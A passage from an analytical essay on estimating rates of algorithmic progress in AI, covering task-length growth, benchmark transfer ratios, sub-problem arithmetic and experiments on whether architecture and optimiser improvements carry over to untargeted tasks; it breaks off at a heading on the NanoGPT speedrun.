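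Zhu's checks also show a weakness in combined scores. One test could examine nine of the linking benchmarks, and six of them showed signs that newer models might have trained on the questions. Removing these six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. Yet under two of three statistical treatments, it lowered the estimated yearly price decline by 0.40 and 0.51 log points, more than half of the decline in each case. A rate of progress depends on the distances between models, which can be wrong even when the ranking is right. The same problem could affect the 6-fold estimate from combined scores, which uses those distances to calculate both k and the yearly rise in b.

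### Growth in task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of software and research tasks, then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

Part of this growth came from larger training runs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat the rest as algorithmic progress. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens it by ε%. If g stands for growth in log points per year, then

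g(horizon) = ε × (g(compute) + g(methods))

and therefore

g(methods) = g(horizon) ÷ ε − g(compute)

If task length doubles every seven months, it grows by 1.19 log points a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that each log point of effective compute adds 0.454 log points of task length (ε), so effective compute must grow by 1.19 ÷ 0.454, or 2.62 log points a year. If training compute quadruples each year, that accounts for 1.39 log points. The remaining 1.23 must come from better methods, which would multiply effective compute by about 3.4 a year. Using their actual data, Whitfill and colleagues get 1.27 log points, or about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 3.61 log points, or between 2 and 37 times.

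Like k, the critical number ε comes from comparing models of different sizes within a family, here using only two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks, and tested the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR normally would. In the worked example, changing ε to 0.40 raises the rate to nearly 5 times a year, and 0.50 lowers it to 2.7 times.

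Whitfill and colleagues also had to correct for how these families were trained. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size and gained less from its compute than it could have. They therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, which made the relationship closer to a straight line. The same shortage of data may have lowered k in the combined-score estimate and made its rate of progress too high.

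The estimate of 3.5 is an average over several years. Tadepalli uses METR's more recent doubling time of 131 days, measured since 2023. Putting that into the worked example, with the other values unchanged, gives about 18 times a year. This is rough, because ε and the growth of compute may have changed too, but it shows how much the choice of period matters and would put recent progress in the range of MIRI's catch-up estimates.

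The time-horizon result is only partly independent support for the combined-score result. Both use Llama 3.1 to judge the value of compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues assume that better methods come from spending compute on experiments. In their model, halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the horizon, so their 3.5-fold rate would not continue if compute stopped growing.

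### What these measures add to pre-training estimates

Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time leaves out post-training, which trains models to follow instructions, reason in steps and use tools such as a code editor. Epoch AI lists estimates that individual post-training techniques usually improve performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and that early reasoning models brought roughly a 10-fold gain on science and mathematics benchmarks. Such gains matter especially for METR's tasks, which models complete as agents over many steps.

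Including these gains makes the accounting harder because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. If an analyst counts only pre-training compute, a higher score that came from a large amount of post-training looks like the result of a more efficient method. Epoch AI's Ho thinks no existing estimate fully captures post-training progress. His own guess, counting all training compute, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, and he warns the guess might change from one day to the next.

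Reasoning at run time causes a similar problem. A model that thinks for longer can score higher with the same training compute, so the gain looks like better methods in measures based on training compute, even though users pay for the extra reasoning on every question. The size of the effect varies by task. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores rose by 1.30 logit units a year among the filtered models, but by only 0.68 when they held the cost of running the test fixed. In mathematics, the rate fell from 2.6 to 2.2.

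Price measures include this spending but leave out the cost of training. A developer can reach a given score by training a small model for longer, and a small model is cheaper to run. The price of that score then falls, even though the training compute may have risen. A price trend therefore can't replace a training trend in a forecast of when someone will be able to train a particular system.

### Similar rates for different quantities

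The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that three estimates that seem to confirm each other describe different things. They are Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time, a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the price-based estimate of about 3 times a year. The last two are equivalent to halving times of about 6 and 7½ months.

It attributes the 8 months largely to scale-dependent gains from a few old inventions, based on the small experiments with LSTMs and Transformers. It also suggests that Amodei's figure may count some hardware gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%. If its engineers bring the share back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold gain from better methods. An outsider would see only that the company had more chips and used them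 as well as before, so the outsider's estimate of compute growth would already include that gain. Multiplying the estimate by 1.5 would count it twice.

The essay attributes the price-based figure mainly to distillation, in which small models improve by learning from ever better large ones. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues, whose definition of algorithmic progress includes distillation and better data. But it affects how far the trend can be extended, because gains that depend on larger models would slow if developers stopped making those models.

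*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that its author has no experience of training language models and that its explanations are informed guesses. Its basic warning about measuring progress by price is still sound, as the example of nanochat shows. This small model matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years and a halving time of 9 months. The essay suggests that this fall could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from using the hardware better, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed. Their combined factor of 40 gives a halving time of about 16 months for FLOP, compared with 9 months for dollars.

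Combining such figures therefore requires care. Tadepalli needs the rate at which AI models become cheaper to run, and treats the price-based estimate of 1.17 log points as the most direct evidence. Because it comes from few models over a short period, he combines it with three estimates of training efficiency and gets 0.92, or 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This is defensible if training and running costs fall at similar rates, but combining the estimates doesn't show whether they do. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a single range of 3 to 60 times a year for the fall in training compute. The lower end covers only pre-training, while the upper end also includes post-training and learning from stronger models, so much of the range reflects different definitions.

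The table lists the main estimates and what each holds fixed. The ranges are not directly comparable, because some are statistical intervals, some are the spread between methods and some are personal judgements.

| Source | What stays fixed | What falls | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | Training FLOP | 1.7 times | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy on a fitted curve | Training FLOP | 2.5 times | 1.4–10 |
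| Ho and colleagues | Loss on text | Pre-training FLOP | 2.8 times | 1.5–64 |
| Patel and Han | Average score on ten easy benchmarks, in small runs | Pre-training FLOP | 1.6 times | not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined score, frontier models, no distillation | Training FLOP | 6 times | 1–50 |
| The same, direct comparison | Combined score | Training FLOP | 10 times | 2–400 |
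| MIRI | Benchmark index score that an earlier model had reached | Training FLOP of the cheapest model | 16 to 60 times | 2–200 (overall judgement, centred on 20) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | Training FLOP | 3.5 times | 2–37 |
| Epoch AI's Ho | General capability | All training FLOP, including post-training | 10 times (a guess) | 2–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | GPQA Diamond score, open models, hardware prices | Price of running the whole test | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 |
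| Zhu | Combined score, models of all qualities | List price per token, including hardware gains | 1.7 times | 1.1–2.4 |

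## Why progress on a targeted benchmark may not match progress on other tasks

Image accuracy, text loss and combined benchmark scores all come from tests that many developers want to do well on. Progress on tasks that nobody has worked on directly could be slower or faster, and there are good arguments for both.

In her 2020 forecast of transformative AI, Ajeya Cotra used Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for ImageNet as her main evidence on algorithmic progress, but she argued that the progress relevant to her forecast was probably slower. She explained in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021) that she was estimating the compute needed to train a single model that would make the economy grow ten times faster if many copies were at work. Such a model would have to automate a wide variety of tasks.

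Cotra assumed that the compute needed to train a transformative model would fall more slowly than the measured rate, though she expected some readers to adjust the rate in the other direction. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* quotes her reasons. ImageNet is a narrow problem with a simple, well-defined benchmark, so large groups of researchers could optimise for it directly. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so researchers can reduce the compute it needs only through work on proxies. For instance, an architecture that reduces the compute needed to train language models may also suit a transformative model. Such a model may also require progress on several partly independent sub-problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

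### General and task-specific gains

A simple formula captures the argument about proxies. In log points per year, the growth of efficiency on a task is

r = g + s

where g is the gain from general methods that reach the task and s is the gain from work specific to it. For an untargeted task, s is zero. Writing B for the benchmark and U for the untargeted task, the transfer ratio is

transfer ratio = r_U / r_B = g_U / (g_B + s_B)

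Suppose a benchmark has a halving time of 16 months, or 0.52 log points a year, of which 0.39 comes from general methods and 0.13 from work specific to the benchmark. If the general methods help an untargeted task equally, the transfer ratio is 0.39/0.52, or 0.75, and the untargeted task has a halving time of 21 months. If they help it half as much, the ratio is 0.375 and the halving time is 43 months. The ratio can therefore be low even when little of the benchmark's progress came from specialised work. It can also be above one if general methods suit the untargeted task better, or if the models used for that task are larger and the gains grow with scale.

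A benchmark trend gives only the sum of g_B and s_B. We can judge how much of it is general only by looking at the techniques behind it. Hernandez and Brown describe the five techniques they credit for the ImageNet result as "relatively task-agnostic". Residual connections and normalisation, for example, are not specific to photographs, and today's language models use versions of both. Even if the last step in the ImageNet series, EfficientNet's 1.8-fold gain, were entirely specific to photographs, the remaining 25-fold gain would be 85% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The halving time would rise only from about 15 months to 18.

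However, a general technique can produce a network tuned to one task. Architecture search works on any task that has a score, but a search that ranks designs by their accuracy on photographs will find designs that are good for photographs. Another task gets the full benefit only if someone repeats the search for it, which nobody does for an untargeted task. The same is true of appropriate scaling, which fits a network's size to a particular target score. The list of techniques is good evidence that researchers could have made similar gains elsewhere if they had tried, but weaker evidence that a task gets those gains when nobody is trying.

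The share of progress that is general may also be smaller for language models than for image classifiers, because much of their recent progress comes from data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. It treats better data separately and notes that companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts. Expert answers about tax law presumably help a model with tax law much more than with controlling a robot.

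By the essay's guesses about nanochat, better learning algorithms contributed a factor of 5 and better data a factor of 8. If an untargeted task benefited only from the better algorithms, the transfer ratio would be ln 5 / ln 40, or 0.44, and the halving time would be 36 months instead of 16. That is probably too pessimistic for most text tasks, since carefully chosen educational material should help with more than the targeted tests, but it might be about right for a task far from anything in the training data.

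### How researchers come to measure some tasks and not others

Measured tasks may also be unusual because of how they came to be measured. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) used evidence mostly from before the current wave of neural networks and concluded that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as hardware to progress in those domains.

| Area | Progress | Role of hardware |
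|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula) | Solving time fell 12–29% a year from 2007 to 2011 | Little change over the period |
| Chess | About 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for four decades | About half of the progress |
| Go | About one stone, a unit of handicap, a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring | The largest number factored grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear |
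| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Mixed-integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year | None, since the tests used the same modern hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

The satisfiability figures come from Grace's detailed tables. Her summary gives a lower range of 5–15% a year and does not explain the difference. AI Impacts, a research group that summarises her findings, cautions that they have not been updated since 2013 and that machine learning has progressed faster since then.

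Rates of algorithmic progress vary widely even among tasks that many people work on. For industrial and handcrafted satisfiability problems, solving time fell by 19% a year, halving about every 39 months. For mixed-integer programming, it halved about every 12 months. If a neglected task progressed a third as fast as a benchmark, neglect would be only one possible explanation, because two targeted tasks can differ by that much.

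Grace warns that most of her estimates are probably optimistic, because people tend to notice and report on problems where progress is fast, and some authors choose examples to show how much algorithms have improved. She also expects qualities that are easy to measure to improve faster than "more nebulous qualities", especially when researchers use the measurements to guide their work. In voice recognition, for example, accuracy in a few specific circumstances is easier to measure than the range of circumstances in which the software works well, though users may care more about the range.

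Satisfiability gives a rough idea of how large the bias can be. The 19% figure comes from 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions, so the organisers had chosen them before anyone knew how much solvers would improve. The computer scientist João Marques-Silva instead chose problems to illustrate fast progress. On one, the solving time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a factor of about 16,000, though faster hardware may have contributed. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022) says that many bold claims about algorithmic progress had rested on inadequate data or narrow problems, so it surveys 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers.

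Researchers tend to stay with problems on which their methods are working, so a well-studied problem may be one where progress is easier. This selection bias would exist even if nobody did any benchmark-specific work. It could affect Hernandez and Brown's results, because one of their criteria for choosing tasks was general agreement that progress had been large. They acknowledge that heavily funded problems may tend to be those where the field is advancing, and that an ideal measure would cover the questions people consider most important.

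Developers may also tune their programs to the known test problems, which Grace could partly test. The competitions reuse some industrial and handcrafted problems, but generate new random ones every time. If tuning explained much of the progress, solvers should have improved less on the random problems. Grace reports that they improved more, and concludes that tuning was probably not a big factor. Her tables only partly support this. Among the random problems, the time for the harder ones (the 75th percentile) fell 29% a year, but the time for the easier ones (the 25th percentile) fell only 12%, less than the 19% for the reused problems. The new random problems are also still the kind that developers were working on, so progress on them shows that the gains extend to new examples of a targeted task, but not that they extend to untargeted tasks.

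### Sub-problems that improve at different rates

Cotra's argument about sub-problems is separate from all this, and would hold even if every sub-problem were a benchmark. If a task has several components, each with its own compute requirement C_i and halving time h_i, the total requirement after time t is

C(t) = C₁ × 2^(−t/h₁) + C₂ × 2^(−t/h₂) + …

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two components each take half the compute at the start, and that the compute required halves every 16 months for one and every 48 months for the other. After eight years, the first component's requirement has halved six times, to 1/64 of its original level, and the second's has halved twice, to 1/4. Together they need 0.5/64 + 0.5/4, or about 0.133, of the original total, a reduction by a factor of about 7.5.

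| Years | Fall if both halved every 16 months | Actual fall | Slower component's share of the total | Average halving time so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 times | 3.2 times | 80% | 29 months |
| 8 | 64 times | 7.5 times | 94% | 33 months |
| 16 | 4,096 times | 32 times | over 99% | 38 months |

The total's halving time starts at 24 months and rises towards 48 months as the faster component shrinks to almost nothing. A forecaster who measured only the faster component, because it had the better benchmark, would overestimate eight years of progress by a factor of more than eight.

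The large slowdown in the table requires a lasting difference in the components' rates of improvement, not just many sub-problems. If both components' requirements halved every 16 months, the total would too. Luck can make a small difference even when the expected rates are equal. For example, if one component's requirement happened to fall 128-fold and the other's 32-fold, the total would fall 51-fold, compared with 64-fold if both had fallen 64-fold.

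Cotra's argument also requires the slower component to take a substantial part of the compute. If that component started at 10% of the total, the total would fall 26-fold in eight years, a halving time of about 21 months. If it started at 1%, the total would fall 56-fold, a halving time of about 17 months. Cotra gives vision, language and motor control as examples but does not estimate how the compute would divide between them, so her argument indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

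More fundamentally, Cotra's argument requires that the compute needed for the sub-problems adds up to the total. If the sub-problems' requirements multiply instead, independent progress on each makes the total fall faster. A language model's training compute, for example, depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. If one line of research halved the parameters needed every 16 months and another halved the tokens needed every 48 months, compute would fall by a factor of 256 (64 × 4) in eight years. That is a halving time of 12 months, shorter than either alone. The compute for training vision, language and motor control separately would add, so Cotra's examples fit her argument, but the argument does not apply to every way of dividing up a task.

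A developer may also be able to leave out the slow component. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model could have gaps in its abilities, and that several specialised models might together have a transformative effect before any single model could. If motor control improved slowly, a model that only did office work and research might still transform the economy. If the slow component were essential, developers would have a growing reason to work on it. The illustration keeps the component's halving time fixed, even though it accounts for 94% of the compute after eight years. In reality, a share that large would probably attract a lot of researchers.

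### Gains before a capability first appears

Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates algorithmic progress, mainly because it doesn't count AlexNet's improvement over earlier systems. They think the biggest gains often come before a capability first appears, when reaching it with older methods would have taken too much compute to try.

Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari video games. Scaling it up to match AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. Earlier, the only method available for many problems was brute-force search, which would have needed an astronomical amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown suggest that new capabilities might represent a 100-fold efficiency gain or more. They think these gains, which the ImageNet figure leaves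 out, matter more than any domain-specific progress it includes.

For a forecaster, this is the strongest reason to think the benchmark rate could be too slow. Nobody has built transformative AI yet, so the relevant progress is the progress made before a capability appears.

Some of Marques-Silva's satisfiability results show the same pattern. Solvers from 1994 and 1996 failed to solve one problem within the limit of 1,800 seconds. A solver from 2003 solved it in 17 seconds, at least 100 times faster. Another solver from that year took 111 seconds, and one from 2008 took 45. An analyst who started measuring from the first success would have found no progress. In the competitions, too, solvers improved by 24% a year on problems that initially took more than 100 seconds, compared with 9% on those that took less than a second. Part of that difference could be noise, since a problem that happened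 to take unusually long in one competition would tend to take less time in the next.

But converting a large gain into a rate requires knowing how long it took. If AlexNet was 100 times as efficient as its predecessors, multiplying that by the 44-fold gain gives 4,400-fold, and a halving time of 7 months if it all happened in the seven years that Hernandez and Brown studied. But AlexNet's methods took years to develop, and spreading the same gain over five more years, or twelve in total, gives a halving time of 12 months. The comparison with brute-force search covers the whole history of a field, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing about the next decade from the enormous factor it produces.

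AlexNet is also a doubtful example of a leap in methods. Grace quotes a 2013 email in which Yann LeCun explains why it won the ImageNet competition. He credits a very efficient implementation on graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying out various tricks, applied to what he calls a "relatively well established method". LeCun pioneered this type of network, so he had some reason to stress its age. If he is even partly right, much of the leap came from developers finally being able to use enough compute, and it would be a mistake to count all of it as algorithmic progress.

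Survivorship bias is a further problem, because researchers can study the leap that first made a capability possible only if the capability arrived. None of the solvers Marques-Silva reports from 1994 to 2008 could solve one of his problems, c6288. In 1994 nobody could have known from the benchmark trends which of his unsolved problems would be solved within two years and which would still be unsolved after fourteen. Forecasters are in the same position with tasks that no AI system can yet do. The gain that makes such a task feasible might be enormous, but it might also not come for decades.

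Some forecasts account for such leaps separately. Cotra distinguishes between steady progress from repeated improvements to architectures and learning algorithms, and the chance of a breakthrough that takes training a transformative model from practically impossible to broadly feasible. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) similarly contrasts gradual improvement with rare jumps such as the Transformer. If a forecaster estimates the compute needed with today's methods and adds a separate probability of a breakthrough, raising the steady rate to include past breakthroughs would count breakthroughs twice. Hernandez and Brown's argument is therefore a good reason to take much faster progress seriously, but it can't support a particular faster rate.

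### When developers begin to train for a neglected task

The argument about proxies no longer applies once developers start training for the task itself. The task then has its own specific term s, and its halving time can approach that of an established benchmark. Suppose the compute needed for a task halves every 32 months for four years while nobody works on it, then every 16 months for the next four years while developers do. The compute needed falls about 23-fold over the eight years, compared with 8-fold if nobody had worked on the task and 64-fold if developers had worked on it throughout. The date when developers start can therefore matter as much as the transfer ratio.

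Progress right after the switch could be faster still, because there may be many ideas that nobody has tried on a neglected task, like the unused theory behind CPLEX's 1998 speed-up. It would be hard to predict such a burst from the slow years before it, or later progress from the burst.

AI companies have strong reasons to make this switch for any task that customers will pay for, and they now have a general way to do it: buying expert data or building training environments. Cotra's argument is weakest for such tasks. It holds up better for qualities that are hard to score, because developers usually train models to do well on a test of the task, which can miss those qualities. Training on simulated office work may raise a model's scores on the simulation much more than its usefulness in real offices, just as voice recognition could improve in a quiet room and still fail on a busy street.

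Transformative AI will probably involve both tasks that developers can target and tasks that they can't. Nobody can use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth as a training signal, but developers can target many of the jobs that would contribute to it. The parts they can score would improve at roughly the benchmark rate, while any essential part they can't score would still depend on general methods. If those methods reduced the compute needed for that part only slowly, it would eventually account for most of the compute still needed, as the slower component does in the illustration.

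## Experiments on whether improvements carry over to tasks nobody tuned for

Several research teams have taken methods that did well on one benchmark and tried them on other tasks. Their results are the most direct evidence on the transfer ratio, but they only bound it loosely, because most of these teams measured how much a newer method raised the score rather than how much compute it saved at a fixed score.

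### From ImageNet to other image datasets

In the 2010s, vision researchers commonly assumed that networks with better results on ImageNet would also do better on other image tasks. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested this with 16 networks whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. They applied each network to 12 other image datasets, which covered subjects such as food, birds, cars and flowers and had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each.

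They did this in three ways. They kept the ImageNet-trained network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output, they fine-tuned the network by continuing to train all of its parameters on the new images, and they trained the same architecture from scratch. For each method, they calculated the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new datasets, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

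| How the network learned the new task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only a final classifier trained | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 |
| From scratch, all 12 datasets | 0.55 |
| From scratch, the 5 larger datasets | 0.86 |
| From scratch, the 7 datasets with under 10,000 images | 0.29 (not significant) |

The from-scratch results are the most relevant to algorithmic progress, because the new task benefits only from the architecture, not from anything the network learned from ImageNet's photographs. Better architectures helped reliably when the new task had plenty of data, but the evidence is much weaker for tasks with few examples.

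Kornblith and colleagues also found a clear case of tuning to the benchmark. Four common training settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. But when only the final classifier was trained on each new task, the same settings lowered accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. Fine-tuning the whole network removed most of this loss. Among networks released by other developers, which were trained with a mixture of settings, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other datasets was no longer significant.

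In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) reached a less encouraging conclusion. They noticed that all 12 of the earlier datasets contained web images, as ImageNet does. They chose six datasets that specialists had assembled for practical purposes and fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to designs from 2022, on each. For the networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet, they fitted a line relating the ImageNet score to the score on the new dataset.

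| Dataset | Points gained per extra ImageNet point | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Networks that scored ten points higher on ImageNet scored about one point higher on the camera-trap photographs. The trends look much stronger if the oldest networks are included, so early progress on ImageNet probably carried over better than later progress.

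A lack of room to improve could explain the results for the satellite images, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. It doesn't explain the results for eye disease, where better ImageNet architectures did not raise the score but other changes did. Fang and colleagues raised it by at least 0.03 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) with larger images, more training data and more varied distortions of the training images. Their best submission scored 0.896, still below the 0.936 that had won a public competition on the same data.

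The two studies mostly disagree because they used different kinds of images. Fang and colleagues repeated the earlier test on one of the web datasets, CIFAR-10, and again found a strong correlation, so their procedure did not cause the disagreement. They also found that the number of categories, the amount of training data and the size of the networks did not explain it. The practical datasets are further from ImageNet than the web datasets are, by a standard measure of how much two image collections differ. But this distance can't fully explain the results, because ImageNet progress helped more with microscope images of proteins than with ordinary photographs of leaves.

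The studies' different statistical methods probably exaggerate the contrast between their results. Kornblith and colleagues averaged each network's results over 12 datasets before calculating the correlation, which cancels out much of the noise. They also used log odds, a scale on which a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. Fang and colleagues analysed each dataset separately and fitted their lines to raw scores, which make gains at the high end look small.

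### Converting accuracy into compute

A slope of 0.11 does not mean a transfer ratio of 0.11. Suppose that new methods raise accuracy by ΔB points on the benchmark and ΔU points on the untargeted task, with compute unchanged. Suppose also that ten times as much compute would raise accuracy by b points on the benchmark and u points on the untargeted task. The new methods are then worth ΔB/b tenfold increases in compute on the benchmark and ΔU/u on the other task, so

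transfer ratio = (ΔU / ΔB) × (b / u)

If extra compute raises accuracy equally on both tasks, a slope of 0.11 gives a ratio of 0.11. If a tenfold increase in compute adds five points on ImageNet but only half a point on the camera-trap photographs, the ratio is 1.1. The same accuracy results fit both cases, and Fang and colleagues did not measure how much extra compute improves accuracy on either task (b and u).

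Comparing only accuracy can also hide a saving in compute. In the cassava competition, the winning team's EfficientNet scored 89.5% and its MobileNet, designed for phones, scored 89.4%. With accuracy this close, the model that used less compute is the more efficient one. On ImageNet, MobileNet had matched AlexNet with about an eleventh of the training compute. If it did the same on cassava leaves, the full saving would have carried over, even with no gain in accuracy.

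Accuracy can still rule out some values of the transfer ratio. If a new method scores higher with the same compute, the ratio is above zero. If it scores no higher, but extra compute would have raised the score, the ratio is about zero. If extra compute would not have helped either, the comparison is uninformative. These bounds are approximate for Fang and colleagues' results because their networks differ in compute as well as in design.

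### Changes to the Transformer

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, controlled compute better. They implemented more than 40 published Transformer modifications in one codebase and compared each with a standard model of 223 million parameters, keeping either the number of parameters or the number of operations about the same. They pre-trained every version on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarising news articles and answering factual questions. Separately, they trained each version to translate from English to German.

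Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. The table shows some that helped and some that did not. Lower is better for loss, and higher is better for the other scores.

| Version | Pre-training loss | Understanding | Summaries | Questions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.838 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| SwiGLU activation | 1.789 | 76.0 | 18.2 | 24.3 | 27.0 |
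| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 75.5 | 17.9 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| Switch Transformer (mixture-of-experts) | 1.758 | 75.4 | 18.0 | 26.2 | 26.8 |
| Evolved Transformer (from architecture search) | 1.863 | 73.7 | 10.8 | 24.1 | 26.6 |
| Transparent attention | 1.874 | 54.3 | 10.4 | 21.2 | 26.8 |

This result combines two kinds of failure, although it is often taken as evidence that improvements do not transfer. Many of the modifications did not lower the pre-training loss, so they failed in another team's code, whatever the task. Far fewer helped on one task and hurt on another, as transparent attention did. Most of the modifications that worked at all worked on every task, which is encouraging for the transfer ratio. A method that other teams can't reproduce is also unlikely to add much to a long benchmark trend.

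The standard model's loss fell from 2.182 to 1.838 as training became eight times longer. If it kept falling at the same proportional rate, the standard model would need roughly 1.4 times as much training compute to match SwiGLU. Narang and colleagues report scores on the other tasks but not how those scores change with compute, so the same calculation isn't possible there. The rank correlation between pre-training performance and task score was 0.87 for understanding, 0.80 for summaries and 0.69 for factual questions, so loss predicted scores on factual questions least well.

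The comparison may be unfair to some modifications because Narang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed. When they tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the standard model's 2.182 at the same stage. They also found that modifications invented in their own codebase did unusually well, which suggests that implementation details matter.

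In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 modifications, most of them newer. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and averaged the scores on 12 tests. To estimate the noise, they trained the standard model three times from different random starting points and found a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points.

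Six modifications beat the standard model by more than two standard deviations, but with 19 comparisons there is about a 62% chance of at least one false positive at the usual threshold. Two modifications were still significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. One, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, gained about 0.9 points at both sizes, although its inventors had tested it only up to 340 million parameters.

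All seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger standard model only once, and an unlucky run would make all seven look good. But bad luck alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 0.9 points if the noise is similar at both sizes. Small improvements may therefore carry over to larger models more often than the strict count of two suggests. The modifications' ranking changed almost completely between sizes, so the smaller runs were a poor guide to which one would help most.

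Some modifications damaged task scores far more than loss. Replacing one step of the attention mechanism with a sigmoid function raised the loss by 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. Ho and colleagues estimated their halving time for language models entirely from loss, so such a method could appear nearly as good as the standard one in their estimate. Developers would probably notice a failure this large, but only on tasks they test.

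### Timing training on altered tasks

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) measured the time needed to reach a fixed score, so they didn't have to convert accuracy into compute. Their benchmark, AlgoPerf, tests training algorithms, mainly the optimiser and the rules for setting it, while the network and the hardware stay the same. Entrants must use the same algorithm for all eight tasks, which include classifying images, recognising speech, translating, reconstructing MRI scans and predicting the properties of chemicals.

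Dahl and colleagues also created 24 variants of these tasks to simulate new problems. A variant might use a different activation function or a different kind of normalisation. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first competition. The organisers used six variants and could generate them only after the 18 submissions were final. A submission that failed on a variant lost its score on the original task too.

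The winner in the main category, Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28% faster than the baseline on average. Kasimbeg and colleagues don't calculate a transfer ratio, but their published times allow a rough estimate. The baseline and four entries reached the target on five tasks and on the variants of all five. For these four entries, the table gives the geometric mean speed-up over the baseline on the tasks and on the variants, including some times that were too slow to count for the competition score. The last column estimates the transfer ratio by dividing the logarithm of one speed-up by the logarithm of the other.

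| Entry | Speed-up on original tasks | Speed-up on variants | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 1.45 times | 2.07 times | 1.95 |
| Schedule Free AdamW | 1.56 times | 1.57 times | 1.0 |
| Cyclic LR | 1.19 times | 1.07 times | 0.4 |
| NadamP | 1.04 times | 0.96 times | below zero |

The ratios in the last two rows are mostly noise because each divides one small gain by another. The two entries with substantial gains kept all of their advantage on the variants. Distributed Shampoo's ratio of nearly 2 is probably too high. The baseline's designers chose its settings with the original tasks in mind, which may have made it relatively slow on the variants. Rounding also affects the ratio, since Distributed Shampoo finished one variant in 3% of the allowed time. Without that variant, its ratio is 1.8.

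These results come closest to measuring a transfer ratio. They are good evidence that a gain can survive small changes to a task, but much weaker evidence about a task that nobody has worked on, because each variant has the same data as the original task and nearly the same network. The rules also gave entrants a strong reason to make their algorithms robust, which most benchmarks do not.

The gains also varied widely between the original tasks, with Distributed Shampoo's speed-up ranging from 1.05 times for one of the speech recognisers to 2.3 times for chemical properties. Even if general methods carry over well on average, the average gain could be far off for any single task.

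### The NanoGPT speedrun

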